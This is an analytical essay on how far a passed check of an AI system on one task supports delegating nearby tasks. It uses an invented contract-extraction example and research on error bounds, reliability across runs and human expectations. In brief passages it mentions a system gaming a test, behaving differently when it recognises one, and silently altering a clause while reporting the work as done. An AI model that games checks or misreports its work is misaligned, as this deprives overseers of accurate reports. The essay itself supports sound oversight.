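# Deciding which nearby tasks to give an AI system after it passes a check on one

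## The inference from a passed check to a nearby task

Delegating a task to an AI system means letting the system do it without a person reviewing every result. The overseer, the person or organisation that decides whether to delegate, normally starts by checking some of the system's work. The system passes if that work is acceptable. The pass applies to the task the overseer checked (the audited task), but the overseer usually also wants to delegate neighbouring tasks, which resemble the audited task in some respect but which nobody has checked. Delegating them because of the pass assumes transfer, meaning that success on one task carries over to another.

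An invented example shows what the decision looks like. A company has an AI system extract payment terms from its supplier contracts: how many days the company has to pay, counted from when, with what discount or penalty. A lawyer compares the system's output on 60 English contracts with the contracts themselves and finds no errors. The company would now like the system to do more with less review, and it has five tasks in mind:

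- extracting the termination clauses from the same contracts
- extracting payment terms from contracts in German
- redrafting a clause
- advising whether to sign
- emailing the supplier

The 60 clean contracts are much better evidence of the system's reliability on some of the five tasks than on others, even though all five involve the same system and the same kind of document, and an employee might do them all in one afternoon.

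### Why overseers extrapolate

The company could avoid the inference by testing every task separately, but this would take many checks. Twenty fields in four languages make 80 extraction tasks, and 60 checks on each would mean 4,800 checks for extraction alone. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) note in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that organisations have limited time for testing, so their tests cover only a subset of the tasks a system will face, and real work is likely to bring combinations of demands that no test included.

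The other option is to keep reviewing every result indefinitely, which gives up most of the time saved. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts if nobody reviewed its output. With an expert reviewing each output and redoing the failures, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the expert let the model keep trying until an attempt was good enough.

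GPT-5 is an old model by now, and it beat the human's work only 39% of the time. But however good a better model's drafts are, review time alone caps the speed-up in this workflow at about 3.6 times, as Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves. The cap is probably somewhat too low, since the 109 minutes of review time come from graders seeing a task for the first time, and a regular reviewer would get quicker. For payment terms, it could also be too high, because confirming that a contract allows 45 days requires finding the passage that says so, which is most of the original job unless the system points to it.

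Overseers will stop reviewing some things, whether or not they have a good argument for it. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), computing power drives down the cost of automating a task while expert checking stays slow and scarce, so organisations deploy unverified work rather than wait. Lijo's condition for stopping is a long run of clean audits "on this kind of task", 352 of them in one worked example. The company has to decide whether termination clauses or German contracts count as the same kind.

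After an AI system passes a check on one task, a person can give it a nearby task with any level of review, from checking every result to checking none. The person might check a random tenth of the output, or only the cases that meet some condition, such as a contract value above a limit. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the choice as two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how much of the work a person hands to the AI and one for how hard the person checks the results. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the range by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for controlling undersea equipment remotely.

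Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable system to ask before each step, or let a limited one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. So a pass alone doesn't determine how much review to drop. Many users of AI are still cautious about delegating. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. They reported using the company's model, Claude, in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. Respondents may have read "fully" in different ways.

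### Performance, ability and propensity

The lawyer observed the system's performance, meaning what it did on the 60 contracts under those conditions. The company wants to know about two things behind that performance that nobody can observe directly.

One is ability, or what the system can do. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition by Harding and Sharadin, by which a model can do something if it would reliably succeed, under appropriate conditions, when it "tries". This excludes isolated successes and those that come from memorising the answers or gaming the test. A system can perform well without the ability, or perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with a student who passes by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails from anxiety. The contract system might pass because the payment terms were always in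 clause 7 and it copied out clause 7. It might fail because the checker's form required a date format it did not produce, although it had read the clause correctly. An overseer has to infer ability from performance. According to *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), this takes data from a variety of tasks, so sixty runs of one task are not enough.

The other is propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines as what a system "tends to do", as opposed to what it can do. A system can have the ability to do a task and still fail because of its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has an age or gender bias. It assigns staff poorly whenever those factors are present and well when they are absent.

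The same paper expresses the difference mathematically. In a standard model from the theory of testing, a system of ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a sets how steeply the curve rises, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only if the tendency lies between the limits. These limits depend on the task, so a degree of caution that suits one task can be too much or too little for another.

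### The five premises

To get from the 60 contracts to any of the five candidate tasks, the overseer needs all of the following:

1. The system does the audited task reliably.
2. The new task is near the audited one.
3. Ability carries over between near tasks.
4. Conduct carries over between them too.
5. An error on the new task would cost no more, and come to light no later, than an error on the audited task.

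Conduct here means how the system behaves where the task leaves it room to choose, such as whether it keeps to its instructions or admits that it found no answer. Premises 1 to 4 support the prediction that the system will do the new task about as well as the old one. Premise 5 is needed to conclude that this is good enough to justify the same reduction in review.

Holmström (2026) says in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that success on one task does not justify delegating adjacent ones, because workflows mix tasks with different "epistemic demands, reversibility, and detectability of error". This list leaves out the system's conduct, which can go wrong even when none of the three factors poses a problem.

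Each premise can fail while the other four hold. Suppose termination clauses are close to payment terms and mistakes in them are no more serious. The 60 contracts may still all have followed one template, or the system may have been lucky. A system that errs on one contract in fifty has about a 30% chance of getting through 60 without a mistake. In either case the system is less reliable on payment terms than the company believes, and the company would carry that overestimate over to termination clauses.

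Advising whether to sign the contract is an example of a task that is far from the one checked. The system reads the same contract, but it now has to judge whether the deal is a good one, which depends on the price, the alternatives and how badly the company needs the goods. Suppose the system is reliable on payment terms, and a manager who knows the business reviews every recommendation before anyone signs, so that bad advice is caught early and with little harm. The pass is still almost no evidence about the quality of the advice. Ability may carry over between near tasks, but this task is not near, and people are prone to misjudge that when two tasks share a document.

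With the German contracts it is hard to dispute the nearness: the field, the type of document and the required output are all the same. Ability can still stop at the language. In fact it can vary a good deal without any change of language. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, had lawyers label 24 public contracts and compared six models' extractions with the labels, field by field. Their score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's extractions were right with how many of the right answers it found. These are the results for two of the models, both since superseded, on four fields that an overseer might easily call neighbours:

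| Field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment term | 0.833 | 0.475 |
| Termination notice window | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Payment period frequency | 0.629 | 0.512 |
| Annual contract value | 0.476 | 0.250 |

Payment terms were the strongest of the four fields for Claude and the second weakest for GPT-5.4, so an overseer who used one model's results to judge the other on nearby tasks would have been misled. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the study comes from Onit, a company testing its own extraction model against these models, and it reports no confidence intervals. Its scoring also did not convert currencies or dates to a common format, which probably explains part of the poor result on contract value. *ContractEval* (2025) found a similar pattern with older and smaller models, which did well on standard clauses such as governing law and struggled with rarer or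 more complex ones.

Conduct matters most in redrafting. Extraction left the system almost no latitude, since a payment term is either in the document or absent from it. A request to shorten a liability clause leaves much more. Even a system that writes good contract language might also soften the cap, or add a notice period that the parties never agreed, and then report the job as done. This could happen without any change in its tendencies, because a habit of filling gaps would have done no harm on the 60 contracts if every one of them stated a payment term. Romero and colleagues describe evidence consistent with this. For one tendency, answering without the necessary information, adding measured propensities to measured abilities helped predict success on tests where half the questions have no answer in the passage supplied. On many other tasks a given propensity makes no difference, so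 a check on such a task would not reveal it.

Emailing the supplier may be the easiest of the five tasks to do well, but it is also the one where a mistake does the most damage. A wrong payment term in a spreadsheet stays inside the company until somebody acts on it, whereas an email takes the error straight to the supplier. The supplier may rely on it, and the company may find out only when the supplier holds it to the offer. In almost the same example, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes sending an external email as irreversible and calls for stricter controls on sending one than on drafting one.

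Under the simplifying assumptions of Lijo's model of checking, a person should stop checking only when the system's error rate is below κ/(c − R). Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error, c is the loss from an error that slips through, and R is the time it takes to repair one that the checker catches, all in minutes. If κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600 for an extraction task, the threshold is about 0.85%. If an error in an email causes ten times the loss, the threshold for email is about 0.08%. An error rate just under 0.85% would therefore justify unreviewed extraction but not unreviewed email, even if the system is equally accurate at both.

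The premises often fail together. Advising on whether to sign is very different from extraction, and mistakes in that advice usually have serious consequences. It is still useful to consider the premises separately because the remedies differ. More checks on payment terms would strengthen the case that the system is reliable on payment terms, but they would not reduce the harm from a bad email. To reduce that harm, the company can have the system draft the email and a person send it.

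### Why the inference feels natural

Most of this argument doesn't need to be spelled out for a human worker. A paralegal who gets the payment terms right in 60 contracts can almost certainly find a termination clause. The paralegal will also say so if they can't read German, and will know that an email to a supplier can commit the company. Prunty and colleagues explain that, when hiring, employers focus on the skills that distinguish candidates and tacitly assume that all candidates share the same basic capacities to perceive, reason and communicate. That assumption holds reasonably well for adult humans, but it fails for AI systems because of their jaggedness, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human one.

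The habit persists anyway, and the workplace encourages it. Holmström observes that adjacent steps in a workflow share inputs, vocabulary and interfaces, so good work on one step makes it easy to assume the same of the next. Many of the engineers Anthropic interviewed described handing over increasingly complex work as their trust grew. One compared it to using Google Maps at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic, new users of the company's coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. This is not evidence that the users are wrong, because the agent was improving over the same period and some of the added trust may have reflected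 that.

The engineers also preferred to hand over work that they could easily verify or where quality was not critical, so growing trust alone does not explain their choices. Both criteria concern how much harm an error would do and how soon someone would notice it, which a person can judge from knowing the work, without knowing much about the system.

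## What a passed check shows about the task that was checked

The 60 contracts without an error bear most directly on the first premise, that the system extracts payment terms reliably. But a system that gets one contract in 25 wrong would still get 60 in a row right about 9% of the time.

### The error bound

Suppose the system gets a share p of the company's contracts wrong. A contract picked at random comes out right with probability 1 − p, and n contracts picked independently all come out right with probability (1 − p)^n. The error bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

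(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system makes no errors in n checks, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is the rate above which more than 95% of samples of n checks would contain at least one error. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen checks the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the underlying result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

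| Clean checks | Error bound | Errors still possible in 10,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

The 490 errors are a worst case, not a forecast. If the company initially considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it should now expect a rate of about 1.6%. But it can't rule out 4.9%, and that bound falls slowly, because cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many checks. The 352 clean audits in Lijo's worked example bring the bound to 0.85%, the threshold for unreviewed extraction in the earlier calculation. Reaching the threshold for unreviewed email would take more than 3,500 clean audits.

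Kaur instead measures the weight of a clean result by how far it should shift the odds between two possible error rates, one half the other. Sixty clean contracts favour a 5% error rate over a 10% one by a factor of about 26, but favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only 1.35. So the lawyer's check is good evidence that the system isn't badly broken, but it does little to show whether the system is excellent or merely good.

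Had the lawyer found one error among the 60, the bound would be 7.7%. A bound below 5% takes 59 checks with no errors or 93 with one, and a bound below 1% takes 299 or 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same method to simulated robots, needs only about 45 clean trials for a 5% bound because it uses 90% confidence rather than 95%. It suggests starting with a few trials and adding more only while the target still looks reachable. An overseer who does this should fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps adding contracts until the bound looks good has more than a 5% chance of stopping on a lucky stretch.

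All of this assumes that the 60 contracts are independent random draws from the contracts the system will later handle, and that the system stays the same. If the lawyer took the 60 most recent contracts, the bound applies only to recent contracts, and the system could do much worse on older ones that use a different template. Kaur lists representative test items as a requirement separate from sample size, and a larger sample does not make up for unrepresentative contracts.

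Dependence between items can weaken the evidence from a check more than it seems. Suppose the 60 contracts come from six suppliers, each with its own template, and the system gets either all or none of a supplier's contracts right. The lawyer has then in effect checked only six contracts, and the bound is 39%.

Changing an AI system's model version, prompt or tool for reading PDFs makes it a different system. Strictly, the count then restarts at zero, though few companies would restart it after a small change. The assumption would also fail if the system behaved differently when it recognised a test.

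### Errors the checker misses

The lawyer can only count the errors she notices. If the true error rate is p and she catches a share s of the errors, 60 clean checks put a bound of 4.9% on s × p, so the bound on p is 4.9% divided by s. If she misses half of all errors, the bound on p rises to about 9.7%, or 970 contracts in 10,000, and she would need about 120 clean checks to bring it back to 4.9%.

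That remedy works only if she misses errors at random. If she compares the number of days but never looks at the date they run from, she will catch no start-date errors, and checking more contracts will not put an upper limit on how common they are. The company can test for this by planting known errors of each kind among the contracts. If the company plants 20 errors and the lawyer catches them all, the same formula gives a detection rate of at least 86%.

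AI judges now do much of this checking, and they make mistakes too. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) puts bounds on how often AI agents choose the right software tool, using a judge that combines fixed rules with a language model. The judge's verdicts matched human judgments on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. Counting its false passes as failures moved the bound by at most 5 percentage points in the two settings reported. A shift of 5 points is tolerable for a system that often fails, but it would roughly double the bound for the contract system.

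Some checks miss failures because they cover the wrong evidence. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and wrote programs to inspect the company's records after each attempt. Many failed attempts ended normally, after the agent had made valid changes to the records. A supervisor who read only the agent's closing message, or confirmed only that each command had run, would have passed many of them.

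Checkers can also be too strict. OpenAI, discussing flaws in coding benchmarks, points out that the tests accompanying a software change can be too narrow because they were written to confirm one particular solution. A system can then do the job properly and still fail. This error is less dangerous for an overseer than passing bad work, since it leads to too much review rather than too little, but it can make a good system look unfit for delegation.

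### Work that passes the tests and fails review

The clearest evidence of how much a check can leave out comes from software, because many projects have both automatic tests and experienced human reviewers. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared the two.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff read 15 of the submissions and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that the four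 would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job.

Fifteen submissions is a small sample, and the reviewers were not the people who run the projects. METR (2026) dealt with both problems in a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automatic tests to score fixes to real software issues. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

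They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some of their rejections must reflect personal judgement or the artificial setting. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, a model's success rate was 24 percentage points higher when measured by the tests than by the maintainers' decisions. The maintainers rejected some patches for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, but rejected others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue.

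The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind current ones, and each model had a single attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not treat them as a limit on what the models can do. So the size of the gap today is unknown. But the gap arose because the tests covered only part of what the maintainers wanted, and that doesn't depend on the model.

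The gap should be smaller for payment terms, since the company wants little beyond the right values, but it could still exist. The system might correctly report 45 days and the lawyer might mark it correct, but the accounts department might assume the 45 days run from the invoice date when the contract counts them from delivery.

### One run and every run

The lawyer saw one output per contract. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and small technical differences, such as how busy the servers are, can change the output even with that randomness turned off. The system might therefore misread a contract that it read correctly the day before.

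This does not affect the error bound if the company also runs the system once on each contract, because the lawyer's sample then reflects the same mixture of hard contracts and unlucky runs. It matters if the company assumes from one correct result that the system handles a contract reliably, and then runs the system on that contract again after every amendment. The lawyer has seen only one pass on that contract, so the upper bound on the system's error rate for it is 95%.

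Researchers measure this kind of reliability with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, estimates it from eight attempts at each task. For each task, it calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, and then it averages over the tasks. If seven of the eight attempts succeed, the success rate on a single run is 87.5%, but only 35 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no failures, so pass^4 is 50%. *Bank-World* notes that this estimate predicts new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays the same.

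Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran its auditing tasks eight times:

| Benchmark | Model | Success on an average run | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
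| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |

The drops are large, but they are limited because Claude Opus 5 always does many tasks correctly and often or always fails others. If every task were equally hard and failures were random, the drops would be much larger, and it would get through 20 runs of a task without a failure only about 0.03% of the time.

A single pass by Claude Opus 5 gives an overseer stronger evidence that the model can do the task reliably than a single pass by Kimi-K3 does. About 71% of Claude Opus 5's successful runs were on tasks that it completed 20 times out of 20, compared with 31% for Kimi-K3, even though the two models' average success rates differ by only 9 points.

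A model's consistency also depends on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 was much steadier than GPT-6 Astra on the auditing tasks, but GPT-6 Astra was steadier on the coding tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), each run five times. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit at least once on 36 coding tasks and every time on 15 of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned it at least once on 47 and every time on 9.

The gap between passing a task once and passing it every time can also be small. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 467 tasks that require long chains of requests to other software. For the leading models, the share of tasks passed in all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average success rate for a single run, compared with 26.3 points below for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

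It is harder to tell whether newer models are becoming more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general research questions and one of airline customer service. They scored each task by (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results. The score ranges from 0 for an even split between success and failure to 1 when every run ends the same way. A model that always fails a task therefore counts as perfectly consistent on it, so this measure has to be read alongside accuracy.

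Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the team's scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87. Scores in an early version of the paper were much lower because a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The corrected scores are probably a little too high, since with only five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% still scores 0.2 on average.

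Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. On the customer-service tasks, Princeton's pages for *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show that accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, while consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. This comparison rests on 26 tasks and one agent setup. Both models are out of date, and the results from *APIFlow-Bench* suggest that the leading models have since become quite consistent on some kinds of work.

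The contract company can find this out for itself with little extra work. The lawyer has already established the right answers for 60 contracts, so a program can run the system on each contract 100 times and compare the results with those answers, without anyone rereading the contracts. This would uncover contracts that the system usually gets right but sometimes gets wrong. It would not lower the 4.9% bound much, because all 6,000 outputs would come from the same 60 contracts.

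### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A system that errs on one contract in a thousand has a 94% chance of passing all 60 checks. Over 10,000 contracts, the company should expect about ten errors and is almost certain to get at least one, even if neither the system nor the contracts change. Ten errors may be acceptable if each does little harm, but if a failure must never happen, passing a test of ordinary size is almost no evidence that it won't.

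Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from tests in which they had not yet occurred. In their main experiments, the failure was a Claude model giving instructions for making one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Their method starts from the probability that a given query produces the bad output. A query that the model refuses 99 times in 100 will probably look safe in a single trial, and recording only a pass or fail leaves out its 1% probability of failure.

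They first estimate this probability p for every query in the test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With a test of 900 queries, they can use the extended line to estimate p for the worst query to expect among 90,000.

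These estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse forecasts at that scale, and in 72% across all test sizes and models. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test alone gives no estimate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, though, a different sample of test queries can give a noticeably different forecast.

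Jones and colleagues also found that with enough queries, the combined risk can be high even when no single query is likely to fail. A company that looked only for problem contracts could miss this risk. If every contract had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on each run, no contract would stand out, but the ten errors would still occur.

The 100 runs of each contract would give the company the kind of data this method needs. The company would still be assuming that the straight line holds for clerical errors, which Jones and colleagues did not test. They tested it on dangerous instructions and on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as power-seeking. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the forecast would apply only to more contracts of the kind the lawyer checked.

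## How people judge which tasks are alike

Even if the system is reliable on payment terms, the company still needs the second premise, that the new task is near the audited one. Almost any two office tasks are near in some respect, so the premise means little until the company says which respect it means.

### Five meanings of "near"

Two tasks may be alike because they concern the same subject, because people find them about equally hard, or because one person does both as part of the same job. They may also need the same abilities to the same degree, or have results that are equally easy to check.

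The company's five candidate tasks rank differently under these meanings. Suppose the clause to redraft limits the supplier's liability, and the email asks the supplier for more time to pay. Until now, a contracts assistant has extracted the payment terms and written to suppliers. A colleague in Munich has handled the German contracts, the lawyer has redrafted clauses, and the purchasing manager has decided what to sign. Neither the assistant nor the lawyer reads German. In the table, the task ranked 1 is nearest to extracting payment terms from English contracts, and tied tasks share a rank.

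| Candidate task | Same subject | Same difficulty for people | Same job | Same demands | Same ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clauses | 3= | 1 | 1= | 2 | 1 |
| German payment terms | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Redrafting a clause | 3= | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Advising whether to sign | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Emailing the supplier | 2 | 2 | 1= | 4 | 2 |

Someone else might reorder the middle ranks, but the biggest differences would probably remain. The German contracts are nearest by subject but furthest by difficulty, because the assistant would have to learn German first. The assistant writes emails every day and the lawyer can read one in a minute, but unlike extraction, writing a good email requires tact and some knowledge of past dealings with the supplier. Termination clauses never rank below joint third, so they are the natural task to try first.

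The company cares about nearness because it hopes that ability will carry over, which depends on what the tasks demand. Ease of checking affects how soon someone notices an error, but not how likely the error is. Subject, difficulty for people and job are the easiest to see, but they are useful only as far as they correlate with demands. Demands are harder to judge. For example, putting German payment terms first in the demands column assumes that the system reads German about as well as English. Capability maps replace such guesses with demand levels scored on fixed scales.

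### What one answer leads people to expect

In practice, people seem to mix several of these meanings. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured what they call the human generalization function. It takes a question and a language model's answer to it, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

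Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs left people's estimates unchanged. The team therefore ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 examples.

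Given one pair of questions that changed a belief and one that didn't, the trained model ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simpler predictor, which used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same benchmark task, did so 69% of the time. So people do generalise within a subject, but they also respond to something in the questions themselves. One respondent wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", and another was put off because the AI system had struggled with an easy question.

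People also change their beliefs more often after a failure than after a success. Over 10,000 random pairs of questions, the trained model's average predicted chance that a belief would change at all was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour made little difference to beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a change more likely. This is sensible if the questions test one underlying ability, because anyone who can answer the chemistry question should be able to answer the colour question. Two tasks can therefore seem much more alike after a failure on one than after a pass.

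### A better model that does worse

A model's success rate depends partly on which tasks people choose to give it. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and every other question incorrectly. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but no single-variable calculus questions, so it is at least as good as Model A on every question.

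Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. The user tries A, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it the 100 arithmetic questions. A gets them all right. The user then tries B, sees it handle arithmetic and advanced calculus, and concludes that it can do mathematics. The user therefore gives B all 300 questions, and it answers 100 wrong. Its error rate is 33%, compared with zero for A.

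B gives 100 more right answers than A and 100 more wrong ones, so the user is worse off with B if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. B would be the worse purchase for the contract company, because an undetected error costs it far more than a correct extraction saves.

The paper also proves that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one does at least as well as the other on every question, as long as the better model fails at least one question and the weaker model gets at least one right. In the proof, people give the better model a question it fails and the weaker model a question it can answer. The proof does not show how often people choose that badly.

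To estimate this, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models with the beliefs people would form about them. The score rewards high confidence on questions the model gets right and low confidence on those it gets wrong. It also depends on how sure a person wants to be before using the model. Someone who insists on 99% is acting as if one wrong answer cancels out 99 right ones, so the score weights errors accordingly. Higher scores are better, and these are the results for four of the eight models:

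| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% threshold but last at 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, ranked first. This is probably because GPT-4 gets more questions right, so people who see one of its answers usually become more confident, including about the questions it will fail. The company's standard for unreviewed extraction, an error rate below about 0.85%, is close to the 99% threshold.

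The reversal is very small, though. At the 99% threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model then gets wrong. This average is roughly 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, and the gap could be partly noise, since the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. With doubts that large, a person who insisted on 99% would probably have used neither model much. The beliefs were also simulated, using BERT to predict what people would believe after seeing a single answer from an unnamed model. All eight models are now very old.

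This is good evidence that people's expectations fit these models poorly, but it only weakly supports the claim that better models do worse in use. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, using a purely mathematical model of people working with AI. In their model, if workers overrate the AI, a more capable system can lower joint output over some range because workers cut their own effort too far. If workers judge the AI accurately or underrate it, a more capable system always helps.

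### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

The user in the calculus example treated mathematics as a single ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do this more with AI than with each other. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and a partner's. The partner was either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the actual scores.

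Without feedback, participants rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, compared with 0.8 points for another person. With feedback, they adjusted their ratings within the first few sets, but never fully.

Kelly and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how closely participants expected a partner's abilities in the four topics to be related. Participants expected a much stronger relationship for AI than for people, even after feedback, although the actual relationship was similar for both. When the weaker AI systems scored below expectations, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their first estimates for mathematics and video games had, on average, already been too low.

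Participants did learn something about their partners' strengths, because a model with a separate ability for each topic fitted participants' estimates better than one with a single general ability. But they didn't separate the topics enough.

In this experiment, the researchers chose language models separately for each topic to match the human partners' scores, so a participant's AI partner could be several systems presented as one. Matching the scores allows a fair comparison of what people expect from humans and AI that perform equally well, but it doesn't show whether a real AI system's abilities are more strongly correlated than a person's.

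If the contract company thinks in the same way, the 60 clean contracts will raise its opinion of the system at all five tasks, including advice. This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that, for most pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. But their respondents saw only one answer, whereas Kelly's participants repeatedly saw scores on whole sets of questions, which is closer to the lawyer's check.

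### Judging by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, studied a different shortcut, the assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests to adults and to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and measured each question's difficulty by the percentage of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and got about a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty.

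They then paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and a 65% chance on the hardest. Their estimate fell by about 0.32 percentage points for each extra point of difficulty, half as steeply as it did for a person. Participants therefore overestimated ChatGPT on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

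Participants' confidence in ChatGPT also rose more after it succeeded on a question that more people had failed. The estimated difference between the hardest and easiest questions in the experiment was about 13 percentage points. A failure lowered confidence more if the question was easy, but the difference was only about 5 points.

In a further experiment, 117 participants chose between a person and an AI over 60 rounds, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best policy was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants then chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants gave it all the questions, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black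 box". The share who split the questions correctly was 55% with the named AI and 73% with the black box.

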